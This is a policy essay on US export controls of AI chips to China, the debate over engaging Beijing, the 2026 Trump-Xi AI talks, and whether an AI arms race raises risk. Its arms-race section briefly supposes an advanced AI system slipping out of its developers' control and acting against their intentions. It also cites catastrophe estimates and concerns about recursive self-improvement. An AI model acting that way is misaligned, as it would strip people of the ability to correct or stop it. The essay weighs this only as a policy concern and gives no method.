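In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which, according to Nvidia's published figures, does six to seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. The following illustration, which is not Tobin's own, applies her 2022 tests for refusing support to a hypothetical order from a Chinese cloud company that wants 10,000 H200s to rent out to AI developers.

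It is hard to tell whether the chips would help modernize China's military, because their users are hard to identify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that American rules require the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale, and require the buyer to vet its own customers. But American officials can't easily inspect a Chinese data center, and Chinese law obliges cloud companies to help with intelligence work. Tobin recommends requiring the seller to prove that a sale is harmless, which the seller probably couldn't do.

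The result of the test on repression is less certain. The police could rent the chips too, but much surveillance software runs on cheaper hardware, so this order might add little to what they can already do.

The result of the competitiveness test depends on which American industry matters more. The sale would help Nvidia and take business from Huawei, but it would also help Chinese developers compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tobin would refuse the sale because she values AI leadership over chip revenue. Someone who thinks Huawei is the greater long-term threat could apply the same test and approve the sale.

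### The H200 decision and Beijing's response

Trump announced the H200 policy on December 8, 2025. On January 13, 2026, Commerce released a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The US government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff. The chips must enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China, and the tariff is due on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

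This was a clear defeat for Tobin, since she and Pottinger had wanted to stop sales of a much weaker chip. But the US still bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 Trump had suggested he might allow a version of a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even a version with half the performance would beat the H100, which the US had banned in 2022. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, said unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to cancelling those controls.

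Soon after Trump approved sales of the H20, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the chip's safety. Rostoum reports in *US Chips and China* that China has halted or discouraged purchases of certain American chips, and concludes that export controls may slow some of China's progress but can't reverse it.

Beijing's reluctance counts against the dependence argument, because American permission can't keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia if their own government tells them not to buy. That reluctance also confirms what Pottinger and Tobin said about self-reliance. But it fits poorly with their claim that China "desperately needs" the chips, unless Beijing has decided to accept a longer shortage to build up Huawei. If Beijing keeps refusing, an American ban changes less than either side supposes, at least for chips that Chinese companies would buy openly.

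### Smuggling and remote access

Chinese companies have other ways to get American chips. In 2025 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Commerce investigators had been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, since 2024. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia and Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Singapore has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia. No charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

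Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia then set up a committee to oversee its export control compliance, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*.

The affair also supports Tobin's complaint about enforcement. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay came from trade diplomacy, and extra investigators and AI monitoring would not have prevented it.

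A larger number of chips may have gone to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, some of which may have bought advanced chips without a license after the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. An industry source quoted by GMA Network put the number in the hundreds of thousands. On May 31, 2026, Commerce announced in posted guidance that it would enforce license requirements for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had been in place since 2023. Even if that is correct, the government had left companies unsure about them for a year.

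A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a company could legally rent a chip it couldn't buy. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill had not become law when the administration acted on its own in November.

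The administration's rule regulates the chips inside the data center instead of the rental service. The bureau filed it on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips in any data center worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200s would reach it, which is a small cluster for a leading AI developer, so the rule should cover most serious training projects.

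The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license.

This is close to what Pottinger and Tobin meant by closing loopholes on "access," and it uses the country-wide approach that Tobin prefers to blacklists. Whether it works depends on whether data centers find out who really owns their customers and whether the bureau, with a reduced staff, checks what the data centers report.

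### How far Huawei has come

The dispute over chip sales depends heavily on how many good chips Huawei can make. If it can make only a few, a ban leaves Chinese developers short of chips and Huawei with little to export, but if it can make plenty, the ban does China less harm and Nvidia loses a market. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. If the industry source's estimate is right, Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have used the licensing gap to buy at least as many American chips as China made at home in 2025.

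The shortage limits what Chinese developers can build. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* calls computing power almost certainly America's largest single advantage over China in AI. It also says that without Biden's controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. This counterfactual supports Tobin's position, though nobody can test it.

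The same CSIS study quotes Wang Qi, a Tencent executive, who said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen America's lead "in the short term." Pottinger and Tobin used Wang's remark but left out that qualifier. The full remark fits Tobin's own image of a speed bump better than it fits the warnings in their article.

Both sides can cite DeepSeek's work with Huawei. DeepSeek has published code that lets its models run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huang and Sacks had warned of this, because when a leading Chinese developer shares such code, it makes switching to Huawei easier for everyone else. Tobin could reply that Beijing wants its companies to switch no matter what Washington lets them buy. Supporters of sales can answer that those companies had already learned from years of bans not to rely on American suppliers. Running a finished model is also easier for a new chip than training one,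 so the code doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

How quickly Huawei can replace Nvidia depends largely on chipmaking equipment. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei can't supply them all without better machines. Estevez credits the equipment controls with keeping China a couple of generations behind. The two camps disagree less about these controls than about Nvidia's sales. Sacks signed the introduction to Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended new restrictions on the components of chipmaking equipment.

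## Objections from supporters of engagement and from those who fear an arms race

People who favor selling chips to China mostly accept that the two countries are in a contest, but they disagree with Tobin about how America can win it. Supporters of engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade, international institutions and regular talks, doubt that Washington should have given up so much else for the contest. Other critics fear that a race to build the most powerful AI will leave both countries less safe, whoever is ahead.

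### The case that engagement failed

Tobin thinks Washington's years of economic talks with Beijing achieved very little. The United States also brought 27 cases against China at the World Trade Organization and won every one that was decided, yet China's conduct hardly changed. One reason is that a WTO ruling deals with a particular measure, which the losing country must normally change without paying for past harm. Beijing can drop one subsidy and help the same company in another way.

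Tobin finds a deeper reason to distrust Chinese commitments in China's political system. Her 2022 article opens with Zhou Qiang, China's chief justice, who had a reputation as a reformer. In 2017 Zhou told legal officials to resist "erroneous" Western ideas such as an independent judiciary. If the courts answer to the party, a foreign company can't rely on a Chinese commitment once the party has a reason to break it.

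Because of this record, Tobin wants Washington to shape its own choices first, then those of its allies, and only then Beijing's. Much of her program therefore consists of subsidies, investment rules and agreements with allies, and little of it depends on China's consent.

The WTO record is more mixed than the count of cases suggests. In a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu found that China had usually responded to complaints by opening its market somewhat, and they wanted Washington to bring more of them. Washington has also weakened the WTO by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in 2019. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The argument for bringing more complaints is also stronger for specific trade barriers than for cheap state loans, which are harder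 to prove and easier to replace.

Tobin and Addis Goldman extended the argument to Trump's second term in *How America Can Stop Getting Played by China* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs. They begin in May 1993, when Bill Clinton signed an order on China's "most favored nation" status, which gave Chinese goods the ordinary tariff rates. China would keep the status each year only if it made "substantial progress" on human rights. American businesses objected, and China threatened to obstruct Washington's diplomatic and trade priorities. Beijing made few, if any, meaningful improvements, but Clinton renewed the status without conditions in 1994.

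Tobin and Goldman argue that accommodation became the default after that. The United States supported China's entry into the WTO in 2001 and then made normal trade relations permanent. Later administrations kept offering dialogue and often treated stability as an end in itself. Tobin and Goldman call stability with a communist dictatorship "a fantasy." In their account, Beijing alternates between friendly words and threats of retaliation, leaving Washington to keep relations calm while China builds its power to coerce.

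Their latest example is Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Trump had threatened sweeping export controls on software and China had restricted exports of rare earths, but the administration backed down. The two sides froze new punitive trade measures for a year. China also made nonbinding promises to help curb the flow of fentanyl and resume limited purchases of American farm goods. Chinese state media boasted that Beijing held America's "core industrial lifeline."

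The 1993 episode is weaker evidence than it appears. Beijing outlasted a threat that Clinton never carried out, so nobody learned how China would have responded to losing its trade status. The episode shows how quickly American companies can defeat a policy that costs them money, and they could do the same to Tobin's program. The Busan meeting supports her warnings about dependence more than it supports a case against talking. Trump gave way because America needed Chinese rare earths, and it would have needed them just as much if he had refused to meet Xi.

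### What supporters of engagement answer

Most defenders of engagement respond to a widespread view that Tobin shares, without naming her. ITIF, whose work Tobin often cites, describes a typical exchange in *The False Case for Cooperation With China* (2025). A group of engagement supporters had criticized the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg in *Foreign Affairs*. ITIF replied that such people avoid pressing Beijing hard on trade because they fear losing engagement altogether. Neither side discussed Tobin, but the dispute concerns her because her 2022 article draws on Friedberg's work.

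One defense of engagement is that critics judge it by a goal it didn't originally have. According to MacroPolo (2019), many critics treat it as a bet that China would become a liberal democracy. But George H.W. Bush first used the term for his decision to keep in contact with Chinese leaders after the Tiananmen crackdown, and the hope that open markets would change China became prominent only under Clinton. The historian Mao Lin argues that American officials in the 1970s saw China as a "frustrated modernizer," more interested in development than in spreading communism, and that engagement has served American interests quite well. Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1972 brought China into a common effort against the Soviet Union.

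This argument is a good defense of Nixon but only a partial answer to Tobin. She complains that engagement failed to stop China from subsidizing its companies and stealing designs, which could be true even if engagement helped contain the Soviet Union.

Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defense secretary, suggested that engagement had more effect inside China than its critics think. In an interview quoted by China Books Review (2025), he said it may have been undermining party rule by creating other centers of power, such as wealthy entrepreneurs. "Xi felt like the Party was losing control," Gates said, and Xi set out to reverse this. If Gates is right, the effect would be hard to repeat because the party now knows what to guard against.

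A stronger argument is that unconditional export controls give Beijing no reason to change its behavior. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar who advised Biden's State Department, warned in her 2022 essay "The China Trap" that Washington was letting competition with China crowd out its own positive aims. The following year, Weiss, Bonnie Glaser and Thomas Christensen argued that deterring China over Taiwan takes reassurance as well as threats. A threat changes behavior only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. By the same logic, if Washington will refuse to sell chips whatever Beijing does, Beijing gains nothing by restraining its subsidies or its spies.

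Tobin replies that Beijing wouldn't restrain them anyway. She points to "dual circulation," a policy in China's 2021 to 2025 plan, which she describes as an attempt to make the world depend more on China while China depends less on the world. A concession on chips probably wouldn't end a policy with such old roots, but Beijing might trade away parts of it.

Foreign Affairs' *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* proposes a much larger deal. It describes two earlier understandings between the countries, one against the Soviet Union and one built on China's economic modernization in the 1990s, and calls the second Trump administration "uniquely well positioned" to reach another. As the essay explains, the first understanding ended with the Soviet Union and the second during Trump's first term, so a new bargain would need some reason to last longer.

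### AI talks in 2026

AI gives supporters of engagement a new argument, because some of its dangers don't depend on who built the system. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Trump was right to put AI on the agenda. The latest American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. A criminal could use either country's models to attack banks in both. This case for talks relies on China's interest in protecting itself, not on trust in Beijing's trade promises.

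The May summit settled little about AI. According to The Wire China, U.S. media reported three planned topics: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The governments agreed to hold further official talks. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) also reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails, but Trump was vaguer. He said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together" on guardrails, and when reporters asked what kind, he answered "standard guardrails," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

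At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two governments took more definite steps. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also did not fully agree on a name. The White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue."

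The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to basic AI safety measures, cut tariffs and maintained the trade truce. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized their disagreement. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Xi's position commits China to very little until someone defines human control and finds a way to verify it.

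Three summits in one year have given the United States and China a way to talk about AI but no known limit on what either may build. Tobin could call this the old habit of treating dialogue as an achievement. Supporters of engagement could reply that an emergency channel is useful even between enemies, and that governments usually set one up before they agree on limits.

This disagreement rests on the factual question of whether Beijing's conduct depends on what Washington does. Tobin can cite the 2006 technology plan, which China adopted long before the chip controls. Her critics can cite the trade truce. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, China suspended its controls on rare earths under the truce while Washington eased some of its controls on chips. Beijing clearly bargains over individual measures, but it is much less certain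 whether it would ever bargain over its industrial strategy.

### The arms-race argument

Critics who fear an arms race start from the possibility that developers could lose control of an advanced AI system, so that it acts against their intentions and they can't stop it. Estimates of this risk vary enormously. In September 2026, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts who spoke to ABC disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but agreed that one on that scale would devastate both countries, so it would matter little which had been ahead.

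The next premise is that racing makes developers less careful. Testing a new model takes time and computing power, so a company that fears being overtaken by a rival has a reason to test less and release sooner. Each company that does so puts more pressure on the others.

Critics also see export controls as a cause of mistrust. Washington has said openly that it wants the largest possible lead, so a Chinese official who hears an American proposal to limit advanced AI may reasonably suspect another attempt to hold China back. Americans in turn suspect that China would sign an agreement and cheat. Neither side will slow down without a way to check on the other, but countries that distrust each other are reluctant to let inspectors into their data centers, which makes the agreement both need harder to reach.

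Several writers made parts of this argument in 2025. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review that neither country could win an AI arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He warned that American talk of a race could help start one. These writers were criticizing a view common in Washington rather than Tobin's articles in particular.

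In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence. The commission that heard Tobin's testimony in February 2025 had recommended such a race three months earlier, in the form of a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes the race so dangerous, because a rival that expects a decisive defeat has a strong motive to attack first. They add that the race would raise the risk of losing control of the technology and could concentrate enough power to undermine democracy at home.

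Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, and races only because it fears the other will. Inspections and reliable communication can solve that problem. Their case for cooperation depends on this view, because in a prisoner's dilemma each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement collapses as soon as either can break it secretly.

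Whether the trust dilemma is a fair description depends on what each government believes about the danger. It fits if both think superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, because then neither wants to build it first. But if Beijing or Washington expects to keep control and gain a military advantage, it would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other completely.

### Would a larger lead make AI safer?

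The main reply to the arms-race argument is that export controls widen the American lead, which gives American companies time to be cautious. A company eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival could spend four extra months testing a model and stay ahead, but if its lead were only two months, the same tests would put it behind.

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many supporters of strict technology controls are most concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. They argue that if this process becomes powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can safely slow down only if China does too. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain commercially from the controls it favors.

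Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double America's compute advantage over China in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030 the effect depends heavily on how well China's own chipmakers do, including Huawei and its suppliers. If they struggle, America would have 17 times China's compute under strict controls and five times under a more permissive policy. If they do well, those figures would be five and three. America's lead in AI need not lengthen in proportion to its compute advantage, because Chinese developers can copy published methods and use their chips more efficiently.

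A lead over China also does not reduce rivalry among American companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI slowed development too, but he mentioned domestic pressure, saying, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Both decisions, reported by ABC News, show that companies can slow down before China agrees to. They also suggest that a company eight months ahead of China may still hurry if another American company is only one month behind.

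The other half of the reply is that controls give Washington bargaining power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes this case most directly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He considers this the only way to change Beijing's calculations. He therefore sees the controls as a way to reach an agreement, rather than an obstacle to one as the arms-race argument holds.

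Events in 2026 fit neither account very well. Washington eased its rules on the H200 before the May summit, which resulted in a promise of more talks. It restricted China's remote access to chips days before the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders still met, kept the trade truce and reportedly agreed on minimum guardrails. Tighter controls evidently don't rule out modest agreements. But nothing the two countries have announced on AI would require either to give up an important advantage, so these summits can't show what it would take to get a serious limit.

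Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that either side is ready for one. She told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition," which makes it hard for them to act together. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," in the same month that he agreed to the AI dialogue.

Tobin's 2022 article, her 2025 testimony and her August 2025 article with Pottinger all treat AI as a source of economic and military power. None of them discusses loss of control over AI systems or argues that a lead would give America time to work on safety. All three recommend staying ahead of China, but none addresses whether America should ever slow its own development or offer chips in return for a safety agreement that it could verify.

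McGuire and the critics of the arms race both want Beijing to accept limits on dangerous AI. They disagree about whether a shortage of chips would make China more or less willing to do so, and no summit has yet tested this.
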